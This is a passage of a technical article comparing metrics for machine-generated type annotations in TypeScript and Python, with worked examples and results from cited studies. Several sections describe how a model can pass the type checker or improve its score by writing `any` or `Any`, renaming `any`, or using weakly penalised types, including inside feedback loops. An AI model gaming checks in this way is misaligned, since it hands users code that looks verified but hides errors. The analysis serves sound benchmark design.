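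Reporting typedness alongside the pass rate makes the all-`any` baseline easy to spot, but a mixed strategy is less obvious. Suppose OpenTau returned its own answer for the 353 files where it passed and wrote `any` everywhere in the other 391. Its pass rate would be close to 100% and its average typedness about 336. All 391 substitutions would rank as improvements under OpenTau's own rule, since each replaces a program that has errors with one that has none.

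The choice of files also makes a penalty on `any` easier to justify. Cassano and colleagues scored each file for quality and dropped those that scored far below the average. Having many trivial annotations lowered a file's score, but this factor had a weight of only 0.11, compared with 0.25 each for the density of function and variable annotations. They also dropped files from which they could not cleanly remove the annotations, including those with type definitions that contain an index signature such as `[key: string]: any`, which allows any property name and leaves the values unspecified. Code that needs `any` is therefore probably rarer in the test than in ordinary projects, where a flat penalty would more often fall on a reasonable choice.

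### Broad types that cost little

Typedness penalises only the types in its table, and it averages over leaves. The following scores for single annotations are derived from the published rule, but the tool's code may count some types differently.

| Annotation | Typedness |
|---|---|
| `unknown` | 1000 |
| `any` or `any[]` | 500 |
| `Record<string, any>` | 250 |
| `Record<string, Record<string, any>>` | 167 |
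| `object` | 0 |
| `number`, for a value that is really a string | 0 |

TypeScript's `object` excludes numbers and strings but otherwise gives a programmer about as little information as `unknown`. Yet the metric applies no penalty to `object` and the maximum penalty to `unknown`. The compiler limits how far a model can exploit this, since reading a property of an `object` usually causes an error. But using `object` for a parameter that the function only stores or passes along would not cause an error.

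`Record<string, any>` describes an object whose property names are strings and whose values can be anything. Its penalty is half that of `any` because the average includes the leaf `string`, which has no penalty. Each further level of nesting adds another `string` and lowers the penalty again, although the values at the bottom remain unchecked.

The penalty on `null` can discourage an informative annotation. If a function returns either a string or `null`, the type `string | null` scores 100 and the less accurate `string` scores 0. TypeScript's compiler would often reject `string` when strict null checks are on, but when they are off, both types pass and `string` gets the better typedness score.

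Wrong types cost nothing if the compiler accepts them, and `any` can be the reason that it does. In another of the paper's examples, OpenTau annotated a function that builds a grid of true and false values. In simplified form:

```ts
function preparePaper(width: number): number[][] {
  const paper: any[] = [];
  paper.push(new Array(width).fill(false));
  return paper;
}
```

The return type should be `boolean[][]`. The compiler accepts `number[][]` because `paper` is an array of `any`, which the compiler inferred from the empty array. In the full function, that `any` raises typedness to about 56 out of 1000. Correcting the return type would not change the score.

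Cassano and colleagues describe typedness as a first step and acknowledge that it doesn't capture partial typedness. Their example is inheritance, where a parent class and a more specific subclass both have weight 0. They suggest adopting finer measures from the theory of gradual types.

### When a model can define its own types

Unlike StenoType, OpenTau fills in annotations but does not write type definitions. Yee built StenoType from StarCoderBase-7b, a seven-billion-parameter code model, and evaluated it on TypeScript code and JavaScript packages.

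Letting a model define types removes a common reason for using `any`, but it also makes a penalty based on names easy to avoid. A model could write `type Data = any` once and annotate 50 parameters as `Data`. By OpenTau's published rule, the name `Data` has weight 0. Even if the score counted the `any` in the definition, the total would be 0.5 over 51 types, or about 10 out of 1000, for a program with no useful types. Unused definitions would also lower the score, since an interface with ten numeric properties adds ten zero-weight leaves to the average. A fair score for such a model would have to replace each name with its definition before assigning weights, and count only the definitions that the program uses.

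### Counting any beside the errors

A simpler approach is to report the number of errors and the number of `any` annotations separately. *Prompt Less, Infer More* does this for Python in comparing its own tool, SALT, with Aider, an open-source coding assistant. The researchers ran both tools with three models and counted the new errors from Pyrefly, Meta's type checker:

| Model | Errors with Aider | Errors with SALT |
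|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2,049 | 1,865 |
| gpt-oss | 925 | 911 |
| GLM-4.7 | 997 | 1,012 |

Aider and SALT have nearly the same error counts with two of the three models. Across all three, Aider wrote 82.3% more standalone `Any` annotations, which can suppress errors, so SALT achieved similar error counts while relying much less on `Any`.

The researchers also compared each standalone `Any` with the developer's annotation. They found that 66.7% of Aider's did not match, compared with 49.0% of SALT's. Because Aider also wrote more `Any` annotations overall, it wrote about two and a half times as many as SALT where the developer had written something else. Where the developer had also written `Any`, the two tools' counts differed by only about 20%. A flat penalty treats matching and mismatched `Any` annotations alike, although only the mismatched ones are evidence of lost information. Separating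 them requires human annotations, which typedness was meant to work without.

Another test comes close to measuring the incentive to write `Any`. For each prediction that differed from the developer's type, the researchers replaced only that prediction with `Any` and ran the checker again. The number of errors stayed the same for 70.7% of Aider's mismatches and 71.4% of SALT's, so writing `Any` would have reduced the count in at most about three cases in ten. With GLM-4.7, about 14% of SALT's annotations differed from the developers', so `Any` would have helped at most about 4% of the time.

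The researchers take the unchanged counts as a sign that many of the mismatches are plausible alternatives. Some probably are, but a wrong type can also pass without an error. If the mismatches include predictions that were already `Any`, replacing those could not have changed the counts, so the share for specific guesses would be lower than 70%.

### Seeding faults

All of these scores judge an annotation by its form. A more direct test is to introduce faults into the program and count how many the type checker reports because of the annotations. Programmers already evaluate test suites this way, using a method called mutation analysis.

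For this measure, `any` is the worst answer and not the best. Suppose a program passes the type checker with some set of annotations, and a researcher changes the code but not the annotations. By the static gradual guarantee, if the faulty program still passes, it also passes with `any` at every site. So every fault that the checker finds in the all-any version, it also finds in the more precise one. The value of the annotations is the number of additional faults:

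value = (faults found with the annotations − faults found with `any` everywhere) / (all seeded faults)

The all-`any` baseline scores zero, and so does every other set of annotations that doesn't help the checker find anything. The formula doesn't use a list of bad types, so renaming `any` or nesting it inside a record doesn't raise the score.

Gopinath and Walkingshaw tried the idea in *How Good are Your Types?* (2017) on two small Python programs with human annotations. They used MutPy, a standard tool, to make small changes to the code, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus sign with a minus. Mypy reported 62 of the 171 faulty versions of one program and 94 of the 677 versions of the other. The programs' own tests caught all of these and others, 142 and 545 in total.

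For the first program, they also made the annotations vaguer in steps, first replacing inner types such as `int` and `str` with `Any` and then simplifying the containers. Mypy reported the same faults at each step. On this evidence, precise annotations were no better than vague ones for finding faults.

The faults themselves are a likely explanation, as Gopinath and Walkingshaw recognise. Of the 62 that mypy reported, 29 came from deleting `self.` in front of an attribute, which leaves an undefined name that mypy can report without knowing any types. The study was also small. The program with varying annotations had 83 lines, and one of the researchers had written it.

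They propose faults that depend more on types, such as swapping two arguments, replacing a list with a set or adding an element of the wrong type to a container. One of their examples, a function that broadcasts a message to a list of servers, shows how such faults could distinguish levels of precision. If both parameters are `Any`, the checker accepts a call with the arguments in the wrong order. If they are `str` and `List[Any]`, it rejects that call but accepts a server whose port number is a string. Only an annotation that specifies the structure of a server lets the checker catch both faults.

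*The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) used real bugs instead of artificial ones. In each, a programmer had used the wrong variable. The researchers took 200 faulty Python functions, annotated the corrected version of each by hand, refined the annotations until the checkers reported no avoidable errors, and then put the bug back. Any new error was therefore due to the bug. Type checking found a notable share of the bugs even in code without annotations, and a larger share in the annotated sample. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers ran pytype alone on the unannotated code but both pytype and mypy on the annotated code.

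Chen and colleagues' procedure would suit predicted types. Annotating the corrected version matters because a model that saw the bug might choose a type that accommodates it. But they left out neural type predictors, citing the computation they require and the difficulty of explaining their answers. *How Well Static Type Checkers Work with Gradual Typing* (2023) compared three checkers on 40 real type-related bugs from ten Python projects but, like Chen's study, evaluated the checkers and not a model's annotations.

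Existing tools could do much of this measurement. According to its documentation, *mutmut*, which tests Python test suites, can run mypy or Pyrefly on each faulty version it generates and discard those the checker rejects. Counting the discarded versions once with the predicted annotations and once with `Any` everywhere would give the value defined above.

*typemut* works in the other direction: it changes the annotations, for example by removing one member of a union, and counts how often the checker reports an error. If nothing in the code depends on the removed member, the original annotation may have been too broad. But the tool skips every `Any` annotation, because changing it would be meaningless. A model could therefore keep a weak annotation out of the calculation by writing `Any` instead, which brings back the original problem.

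Fault seeding is itself biased towards types that are too narrow. If a library function accepts a string or a style object, but the project only ever passes strings, the annotation `str` passes the checker and exposes more faults than the correct union does. But the checker will then reject valid calls from the library's users that pass a style object. *Prompt Less, Infer More* gives such a case, and 121 of the 169 errors it examined in SALT's static analysis were types narrower than the developer's. A benchmark based on seeded faults would also need to include valid changes, and deduct points when the annotations cause the checker to reject one.

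## How do the metrics score the same small program?

The metrics are easiest to compare on a program small enough to score by hand. This one adds up some prices, applies a tax and prints `tea: 7.5`:

```python
def total(prices: list[float], tax: float) -> float:
    return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)

def label(item: str, price: float) -> str:
    return item + ": " + str(price)

print(label("tea", total([2.0, 4.0], 0.25)))
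```

It has six annotation sites, two parameters and a result in each function. Suppose that six predictors produce these versions:

- The human version has the annotations shown above.
- The all-`Any` version has `Any` at every site.
- The unannotated version has no annotations.
- The mixed version has `list[Any]` for `prices`, `Any` for `tax`, `price` and the result of `total`, and `str` for `item` and the result of `label`.
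- The `str` version has the human annotations except for `price: str`, which is wrong.
- The `object` version has the human annotations except for `price: object`, which is broad but true.

A tool could easily infer `object` here because `str()` accepts every Python value, so the body of `label` gives no reason to choose a narrower type. *Prompt Less, Infer More* describes a similar problem with a parameter that a function passes to `open`, which accepts strings, bytes and path objects. SALT narrows such a type by checking what callers pass, which is a float in this program.

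### The scores

The table assumes mypy's default settings. Lower is better for errors, missing rate and typedness.

| Version | Mypy errors | Exact match | Base match | TypeSim | Missing rate | Typedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All-`Any` | 0 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 = 0 | 0 | 1000 × (6 × 0.5)/6 = 500 |
| Unannotated | 0 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 = 0 | 6/6 | 1000 × (6 × 0.5)/6 = 500 |
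| Mixed | 0 | 2/6 | 3/6 | (0.5 + 1 + 1)/6 = 0.417 | 0 | 1000 × (4 × 0.5)/6 = 333 |
| `str` | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | (5 + 0.07)/6 = 0.845 | 0 | 0 |
| `object` | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 | (5 + 0)/6 = 0.833 | 0 | 0 or 167 |

The only error is in the last line of the `str` version, where the program passes a float to a parameter declared as a string. Mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* lists this kind of error as `arg-type`. TypeCheck counts that code, so its scores match the error counts in the table.

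The 0.07 in the `str` row is the similarity of `float` and `str`. In Python 3.12, the version Dong and colleagues used, TypeSim counts 86 different operations across the two types, six of which they share. The same method gives 0.06 for `int` and `str` and 0.60 for `int` and `float`. Both match the published values.

Typedness for the `object` version depends on how one maps OpenTau's TypeScript weights to Python types. Cassano and colleagues' published weights have no entry for `object`, so matching by name gives it a weight of 0. But Python's `object` serves the same purpose as TypeScript's `unknown`, which has a weight of 1.0. With that weight, the version scores 1000 × 1/6 = 167.

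### What the annotations are worth

The next table applies the seeded-fault test to the program. It lists six possible faults and whether mypy would report each one. It leaves out the `str` version, which already has an error.

| Fault | Human | All-`Any` | Unannotated | Mixed | `object` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number instead of a list: `total(4.0, 0.25)` | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| A string among the prices: `total([2.0, "4.0"], 0.25)` | yes | no | no | no | yes |
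| Arguments in the wrong order: `label(total(...), "tea")` | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| No conversion to a string: `item + ": " + price` | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| The prices instead of their total: `label("tea", [2.0, 4.0])` | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A variable name in quotes: `1 + "tax"` | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Faults reported | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Another choice of faults would give other totals, but the table is enough to show that the versions differ in use.

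The pass rate is the same for the human and all-`Any` versions, although mypy reports six faults in one version and a single fault in the other. The agreement scores and typedness differ greatly between the two.

The all-`Any` and unannotated versions get the same scores except for the missing rate. They differ slightly for a programmer, because mypy skips the bodies of unannotated functions and so doesn't report `1 + "tax"` in the unannotated version.

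Mypy's `--strict` option also separates these two versions. Under it, the unannotated version has four errors, two for the missing annotations and two for the calls in the last line, while the all-`Any` version still has none. A benchmark that used `--strict` but counted only TypeCheck's five error codes would not show this difference, because those codes include neither kind of error.

The agreement scores for the mixed version range from 0.33 to 0.50, depending only on how much credit `list[Any]` gets. TypeSim's half credit seems about right for this program, since with `list[Any]`, mypy can report a number in place of the list but not a string inside it.

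If the predictor had correctly declared the result of `total` as `float` and left the other annotations alone, the mixed version's exact match would rise from 2/6 to 3/6, but the program would no longer pass strict mode. Because `tax` is `Any`, the value that `total` returns also has the type `Any`, and strict mode reports an error when a function declared to return a specific type returns `Any`. mypy's *Error codes for optional checks* lists this error as `no-any-return`. Declaring the result as `Any` avoids the error, so when a model has low confidence in a function's parameter types, predicting `Any` for the result too can help the program pass strict mode. The failure is also an exception to the static gradual guarantee, since the fully precise human version passes.

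The `str` and `object` versions have the same exact match and base match. TypeSim is slightly higher for `str` because floats and strings both support addition, multiplication and the `%` operator, even though a string is not a suitable type for `price`. The `object` version does better on error count.

For someone using the code as it stands, `object` is better. It correctly describes what `label` accepts, and mypy reports five of the six faults. In the `str` version, only three of the faults raise the error count above the one error already there. But changing one word would turn the `str` version into the human version, and mypy's message gives the argument's position and both types. The message doesn't show which type is wrong, so a programmer could instead remove the error by converting the total to a string before the call, which would leave the wrong annotation in place.

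OpenTau ranks candidates by errors first and typedness second. If it ranked all six versions, the human and `object` versions would tie for first, or the human version would win if `object` had the weight of `unknown`. The mixed version would come next, followed by the all-`Any` and unannotated versions, which would tie. The `str` version would come last, below two versions with no type information, even though five of its six annotations are correct.

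### Which pairs of metrics separate the versions?

No single column of the score table has six different values, but some pairs of columns do. Exact match and the default error count together separate every version except all-`Any` and unannotated. With `--strict`, exact match and a simple pass or fail separate all six:

| Version | Strict mypy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Human | pass | 6/6 |
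| `object` | pass | 5/6 |
| Mixed | pass | 2/6 |
| All-`Any` | pass | 0/6 |
| `str` | fail | 5/6 |
| Unannotated | fail | 0/6 |

Base match would work as well as exact match here. TypeSim and the missing rate also give six different pairs of values, but the `str` and `object` versions differ by only 0.012, and the wrong annotation scores higher.

Error counts and typedness need no human annotations. In strict mode, the two metrics together tell all six versions apart if `object` is weighted the same as `unknown`. If `object` has no weight, the human and `object` versions tie. Telling all six apart also depends on the wrong annotation causing an error.

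Mypy's `--disallow-any-explicit` option, which `--strict` does not include, also makes the checker penalise `Any`. With both options on, only the human and `object` versions pass. The result is still only pass or fail, so the `str` version, with one wrong word, fails along with the all-`Any` version.

A pair of scores can evaluate a single program well but fail on a benchmark that averages each score separately. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports the share of snippets with no mypy errors alongside exact match and base match. It computes the match scores over all 6,000 snippets, including those with mypy errors.

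Suppose a benchmark contains two copies of the tea program. One tool returns the all-`Any` version for the first copy and the `str` version for the second. Another tool returns the `object` version for the first and writes `bytes` at all six sites in the second. Both tools have a pass rate of 50% and an exact match of 5/12. The first tool's passing copy is the all-`Any` version, which has no correct annotations, while the second tool's is the `object` version, which has five. Reporting exact match separately for the snippets that pass would show this difference, with 0% for the first tool and 83% for the second.

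### The same mistake in a different place

Replacing one annotation in the human version with `Any` gives the same scores whether it is the type of `price` or the return type of `label`. In both cases there are no errors, the missing rate is zero, exact match and base match are 5/6, TypeSim is 0.833 and typedness is 83. With `Any` as the return type of `label`, mypy still reports all six faults, because the program only prints the result. With `Any` as the type of `price`, mypy misses two: the missing conversion to a string and the list passed in place of the total. All of these metrics give each annotation site the same weight, however much of the program depends on it.

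The typedness score can be better for the less useful annotation. Declaring `price` as `object` instead of `Any` lets mypy report the missing conversion, but if `object` has the same weight as `unknown`, typedness worsens from 83 to 167. Exact match, base match and TypeSim do not change.

Error counts depend on which annotation is wrong, but they aren't always proportional to the harm. If the only mistake is `tax: str`, mypy reports two errors, one for the addition inside `total` and one for the call, and TypeCheck counts only the second. If the only mistake is declaring the result of `label` as `float`, mypy reports one error and the TypeCheck score is zero. Exact match is 5/6 in both cases.

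In a longer program, the total number of errors also doesn't show which annotation caused them. The replacement test in *Prompt Less, Infer More* helps identify it. In the `str` version, changing `price` to `Any` removes the error, while the `object` version has no error to remove.

Whether mypy reports the wrong annotation at all depends on where the call is. Many Python programs put such a line inside a function:

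```python
def main():
    print(label("tea", total([2.0, 4.0], 0.25)))

main()
```

Since `main` has no annotations, mypy skips the call, and the `str` version passes. It ties with the `object` version on errors, exact match and base match, but still scores slightly higher on TypeSim. The same thing can happen in a library, where the calls that would expose a wrong parameter type are often in other people's projects.

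## When is a broad type the right answer?

For some code, `any` is the best annotation, and a metric that penalises it in those cases favours a worse one. An example is Yee and Guha's function `f(x)`, which returns `x + x` and must accept either a number or a string. The union `number | string` fails because TypeScript does not allow `+` between two values of that type, although it allows each of the four combinations of number and string.

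Yee and Guha are right that `any` is the only valid annotation if a tool can do no more than fill in the type of `x`. A generic type does not help, since the checker also rejects the addition when the type of `x` is a type variable limited to numbers and strings. But a programmer can write overloads, which are separate signatures for the same function:

```ts
function f(x: number): number;
function f(x: string): string;
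function f(x: any) { return x + x; }
```

TypeScript checks calls against only the first two lines, so it accepts `f(1)` and `f("a")`, infers the right type for each result, and rejects `f(true)`. The `any` in the third line affects only the function's own body. Overloads have a drawback, because TypeScript tries them one at a time and rejects a call with a value of type `number | string`. They are still clearly better than a bare `any` for this program, but a metric that counts occurrences of `any` gives both versions a count of one.

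Python can express the same function in a single signature:

```python
def f[T: (int, str)](x: T) -> T:
    return x + x
```

`T` stands for either `int` or `str` and keeps the same meaning throughout a call. Mypy checks the body once for each type, and both checks pass. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger's RightTyper can find this kind of annotation because it records the types of a call's arguments and result together. If the argument and result are both integers in one call and both strings in another, it gives them the same type variable. Otherwise, it writes a union. TypeSim sometimes scores a correct annotation of this kind as zero, the same as `Any`.

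### Code that is hard to describe with types

Yee and Guha also see no good way to handle `eval` except `any`, since the type checker cannot determine what the text will do when it runs. Data from outside the program raises a similar problem. In TypeScript, `JSON.parse`, which turns text into data, returns `any`, so a program that reads a settings file can use `settings.port` without checking that the file contained a port. Declaring the result as `unknown` is safer because it forces the program to check first. But if existing code has no such check, a tool that isn't allowed to change the code must either use `any` or cause an error at every use.

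In Python, dictionaries are a common source of `Any`. Nsofor and Greenman, who examined more than 5,000 annotations by hand to learn why programmers write it, give the example of a function that takes a discount off an item's price. A shorter version is:

```python
def sale_price(item: Dict[str, Any]) -> int:
    return item["price"] * 0.85
```

`Dict[str, float]` requires every value to be a float, so it would be wrong if an item also had a name. The 221 projects in the study contain 6,831 signatures that use `Any` for dictionary values.

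Even here `Any` hides a mistake. The price is a float, so the function returns a float, but its header declares an `int`. With its default settings, Mypy accepts the returned value because its type is `Any`. A `TypedDict`, which gives each key its own type, would expose the error, but someone has to define it first, and a tool that only fills in annotations can't do that.

Wrapper functions, which take a function and return a modified version of it, have a similar problem. Nsofor and Greenman found 906 functions that accept a bare `Callable` and pass on whatever arguments they receive. Other uses of `Any` were easy to replace. One method in wandb, a machine-learning tool, always raises an exception, so its return type could be `Never`. Methods that return their own object could use `Self`.

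A team that adds types to an old codebase also needs `Any` for a while. Pyrefly's *Why Today's Python Developers Are Embracing Type Hints* describes it as an escape hatch that lets programmers add types gradually without breaking existing code. Respondents to a Python typing survey published by Meta (2025) reported that old code is hard to annotate, particularly when it uses Python's dynamic features. An `Any` on a value from a module that nobody has annotated yet is reasonable, but it should disappear once the module has types. The first of the three phases in Pohle's AgenticTyper only establishes minimal checking, so scoring the output after that phase would measure unfinished work.

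### Functions that accept every value

A parameter can also have a broad type because the function accepts any value. Python's *Typing Best Practices* recommends `object` in this case, for example when the function only passes the value to `str()`. It reserves `Any` for types that the type system cannot express or that would be awkward to write. If someone later adds a call to `.upper()` on the parameter, mypy reports an error for `object` but not for `Any`. TypeScript's `unknown` gives the same protection.

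Programmers often write `Any` where `object` would be enough. Nsofor and Greenman found a function `eq(a: Any, b: Any) -> bool` that only compares its arguments with `==`, which every Python object supports, so `object` would work for both arguments. *Python type hints* (2021) describes the type declarations for Python's `logging` module, which gave log messages the type `Any` although they are documented as strings. The module converts each message to a string, so `object` would have worked there too.

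The types a function accepts can differ from the types its author intends. The guide's rule allows `price` in the tea program to be an `object`, but the narrower `float` lets mypy catch one more mistake.

### How often programmers write any themselves

The most recent figures for Python come from *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* (Asare and Nadi, 2026), which covers 11,021 libraries. The median library annotates 2.33% of its public function parameters as `Any`. Most of the `Any` annotations in the study were on public function parameters.

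Other studies make `Any` look more common. Nsofor and Greenman count 28,478 occurrences in their 221 projects, about 129 per project. They also cite a 2021 study in which Jin and colleagues found that `Any` was the second most common type, after `Optional`, in 19 projects. That ranking probably leaves out plain types such as `str`. The findings are compatible because a few projects that use `Any` heavily can raise a total without changing a median.

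The broadest count for TypeScript comes from *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022), which ran a tool that flags every explicit `any` on 305 applications and found 79,735. The applications averaged about one per 100 lines, with a median of 0.72 and a maximum above ten. The newer figure from Lee and colleagues, 0.24 per human pull request, counts additions to existing code and cannot be compared with a rate per line.

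If `Any` makes up about 2% of a benchmark's labels, dropping those labels changes a model's score by at most about two points. But the benchmark then cannot test whether the model predicts `Any` where it belongs. If the labels were kept, a model would get equal credit for copying the careless `Any` in wandb and the defensible one in a dictionary.

Other broad annotations stay in the ground truth, and some are deliberate. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) removed annotations one at a time from 152 libraries and compared each with the type that the checker Pyright then inferred. Developers had often written something simpler. It suggests that a developer may choose a broader type to hide implementation details or to let callers substitute other types, and it advises against treating every mismatch as a defect, as exact match does. Developers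 also sometimes prefer unsound type declarations, which the checker can let code violate, according to work by Hoeflich and colleagues cited in *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026). Agreement with such an annotation shows that a model made the same choice as the programmer, who may have put convenience ahead of accuracy.

### Types that are too narrow

Tools that record types while a program runs see only the values that occurred, so they tend to write types that are too narrow. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger report that MonkeyType often writes `List[str]` where developers wrote `Sequence[str]`, and that RightTyper, despite its higher TypeSim score, is sometimes too concrete as well. They also found developers annotating variables with broader types than the tool observed. For example, a program might always pass a list to this function:

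```python
def longest(names: list[str]) -> str:
    return max(names, key=len)
```

With this annotation, mypy rejects `longest(("Ann", "Robert"))`, even though the function would work with a tuple. `Sequence[str]` allows both lists and tuples. But it also allows `longest("Ann")`, because a Python string is a sequence of strings, and that call returns `"A"`. The narrower annotation would have caught this mistake.

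Sampling is probably not the main cause of narrow types in RightTyper. The tool checks only some of the elements in containers with more than 32 entries, yet in 99.6% of its container observations it found every type present. Because it cannot observe calls that never happen, it also uses information from the source code. If a method overrides one from a parent class, RightTyper adds the parameter types that the parent's method accepts to those it observed. It can also replace several related types with a common supertype if the supertype has all the operations they share.

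### Protocols lose points under TypeSim

A protocol is a type that lists only the operations a value needs to have:

```python
class HasArea(Protocol):
    def area(self) -> float: ...

def total_area(shapes: Iterable[HasArea]) -> float:
    return sum(s.area() for s in shapes)
```

Any class with a suitable `area` method fits `HasArea`, including classes written later. Python's guide recommends protocols and abstract types for parameters because they let callers pass more types of argument.

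TypeSim compares types by the operations they share, so it rates a short protocol as very different from a class with many methods. Suppose the programmer wrote `Iterable[Polygon]`, and `Polygon` has 20 operations, one of which is `area`. Under the published formula, `Polygon` has a similarity of 1/20 to `HasArea`, a protocol whose only operation is `area`, so `Iterable[HasArea]` scores ½(1 + 0.05) = 0.525. That is only 0.025 higher than `Iterable[Any]`, which scores 0.5, although `Iterable[HasArea]` lets mypy reject a list of strings and `Iterable[Any]` does not. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger saw this effect in their results, where RightTyper lost points for correctly describing a `zip` iterator with the protocol `Iterator`.

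Protocols are not always more accurate, as with QuAC's `SupportsAdd`, which hid a crash from mypy.

### What each mistake costs

A type that is too broad can hide errors. Asare and Nadi cite a study of 40 type-related bugs in which checkers detected 14 before the researchers added annotations and 29 afterwards. Missing type information had therefore hidden 15 of the 40, though the share among all bugs would be smaller. Editors also cannot suggest the methods of a value whose type is `Any`.

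The effect on whole projects is less clear. Bogner and Merkel found that applications with more `any` per line tend to have more code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, but the correlation was weak (0.26). The correlation with a measure of how hard code is to understand was weaker still (0.19). Nsofor and Greenman note that this study found no correlation with the share of commits that fix bugs. Difficult code may lead programmers to write `any`, so the correlations do not show that `any` caused the problems.

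A type that is too narrow makes the checker report errors in valid code. Yee and Guha warn that too many errors can lead a user to turn off a migration tool, and Asare and Nadi found that library developers sometimes remove annotations that cause errors. In a library, the false errors appear in other people's projects. A narrow parameter type does much less harm inside an application, where the checker has access to every call.

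Narrow parameter types are also easier to correct, because widening one does not break existing calls, whereas narrowing one can. Magalhães and colleagues advise maintainers to consider such changes in their compatibility policies. When annotations in the libraries they studied moved between levels of complexity, changes to unions were 3.3 times as common as changes from unions to something else. Some of those changes only adopted newer syntax, but others widened what a function accepts.

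A broad return type restricts what callers can do with the result, so the guide recommends concrete return types. It also advises against returning unions, because callers have to check which type they received, but allows `Any` or `X | Any` if necessary. If a function returns `str | Any`, mypy still rejects operations that strings do not support, but it does not require callers to check the type before every use.

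### What a fair penalty on any would distinguish

A fair penalty would depend on whether the tool had a better option. One could test this by replacing each `any` with a top type and rerunning the checker. If the program still passes, as it would for the function `eq`, the tool should have used `object` or `unknown`. Otherwise, one could try more specific types. If one of them passes without causing the checker to reject valid calls, the `any` has lost information.

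The alternatives to a broad type depend on what the tool is allowed to write. No annotation for `x` other than `any` works in the TypeScript function `f`, so if a tool can only fill in annotations, the benchmark should not penalize it for using `any` there. If a tool can add overloads, the benchmark should penalize it for omitting them, but not for the `any` that remains in the implementation's signature. The same reasoning applies to a dictionary that needs a `TypedDict`.

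The test also needs examples of valid calls, or it would reward types that are too narrow. For example, `Dict[str, float]` might pass in a program whose items contain only numbers, but it would reject an item that includes a name. A project's own tests could supply many valid calls. Yee and Guha deleted the tests from their packages because tests often need extra dependencies, so a benchmark that used them would take more work to build. A Python benchmark would also have to turn on `--check-untyped-defs` so that mypy checks unannotated test functions.

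## What happens when a model revises its annotations until the checker reports no errors?

Many annotation tools now run the type checker themselves. A model proposes annotations, the tool runs the checker and returns any errors to the model, and the model tries again until the checker reports no errors or the tool reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A benchmark runs the checker once, on finished annotations. In a loop, the checker's errors also determine which annotations the model has to change, so the weakness of the pass rate can affect the annotations themselves.

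The tea program shows how. Suppose a model has annotated `price` as a string:

```python
def total(prices: list[float], tax: float) -> float:
    return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)

def label(item: str, price: str) -> str:
    return item + ": " + str(price)

print(label("tea", total([2.0, 4.0], 0.25)))
```

Mypy reports one error:

```
Argument 2 to "label" has incompatible type "float"; expected "str"
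```

The model could respond in several ways:

| Change | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|
| `price` becomes `float` | 0 |
| `price` becomes `Any` | 0 |
| The result of `total` becomes `Any` | 0 |
| The result of `total` becomes `str` | 1 |

Only the first change is right. A model can make the second without knowing what `price` holds. The third puts `Any` on a correct annotation and leaves the wrong one in place, but the loop still ends. The fourth is a wrong guess at a specific type and moves the error into the body of `total`. Because of the static gradual guarantee, changing an annotation to `Any` almost never causes a new error this way, so it is the safest repair if the only aim is to end the loop.

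### TypeWriter's search

Annotation tools used feedback from type checkers before large language models could read error messages. *TypeWriter* (Pradel, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python tool developed at Facebook. A neural network ranks the most likely types for each parameter and return value, and a search tries combinations of them until it finds one that the type checker Pyre accepts.

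In one of their examples, a function looks for a colour in a list and returns it, or returns `None` if there is no match. The network's top guesses are `int` for the colour and `str` for the result, which clash. The search changes the result to `Optional[str]`, its second choice, but the checker still reports an error because the colour is still an `int`. Changing the colour to `str` removes the error. If `Any` had been the second choice for the result, the search could have stopped there, with the colour still declared as an `int`.

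The search minimises this score:

score = missing annotations + (n + 1) × type errors

where n is the number of annotations missing at the start. The files in the Facebook test had seven annotations on average. For a file with seven sites, the score works out as follows:

| Annotations | Score |
|---|---|
| Seven specific types, one of which causes an error | 8 |
| No annotations | 7 |
| Six specific types and one blank | 1 |
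| Six specific types and one `Any` | 0 |
| Seven specific types and no errors | 0 |

Pradel and colleagues' score ranks a file with no annotations above one with six good annotations and a single error, because they chose the weights so that the search would never add type errors to the code. But the score counts `Any` as a filled site, so it ranks `Any` above a blank and level with a correct specific type. OpenTau also puts errors first, but it at least breaks ties by typedness.

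TypeWriter could use `Any` only at sites where its network ranked `Any` among the top candidates. This did happen, and `Any` was the sixth most common type among its correct predictions at Facebook. A language model that revises its annotations in a loop is not limited to a candidate list and can write `Any` at any site.

The Facebook test used 50 files with 346 human annotations. With the better of two search strategies, the results were:

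| Candidates per site | Annotations the checker accepted | Same as the programmer's | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 155 | 21 |
| 3 | 213 | 169 | 44 |
| 5 | 248 | 188 | 60 |

Going from one candidate to five added 72 accepted annotations, but only 33 of these matched the programmer's types. The share of accepted annotations that matched fell from 88% to 76%. More attempts therefore helped the search satisfy the checker more than they helped it find the programmer's types. A mismatch need not be a mistake, since Pradel and colleagues count a bare `List` as a mismatch for `List[str]`, although `List` is less precise.

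The order of the search matters too. Pyre, like many checkers, examines a function's body only if its return type is annotated. TypeWriter therefore fills in return types before parameter types. In the opposite order, a wrong parameter type could pass because the checker had not yet examined the function's body.

### A loop that can give up

A tool can also return nothing when it fails to satisfy the checker. Xue and colleagues tried this with TypeUp, their tool for updating outdated annotations, which runs on GPT-3.5-turbo. If Pyre rejected an annotation, they sent it back to the model up to five times, and recorded no answer if Pyre still rejected the result.

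| | Answers | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Pyre | 472 | 359 | 113 |
| With Pyre | 388 | 326 | 62 |

The loop reduced the number of incorrect annotations by 51, but it also reduced the number of correct ones by 33. Xue and colleagues found that Pyre rejected some correct annotations and accepted some incorrect ones, particularly where a project defined its own types.

They didn't count `Any`, but about 355 of the 388 annotations that passed had the same outermost type as the developer's, so the loop can have replaced a different type with a bare `Any` in at most 33 cases, or 9%. Letting the model give up may have helped, since it did not have to find a type that Pyre would accept. A score that penalised blanks but not `Any` would remove that advantage.

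### Ten rounds with mypy

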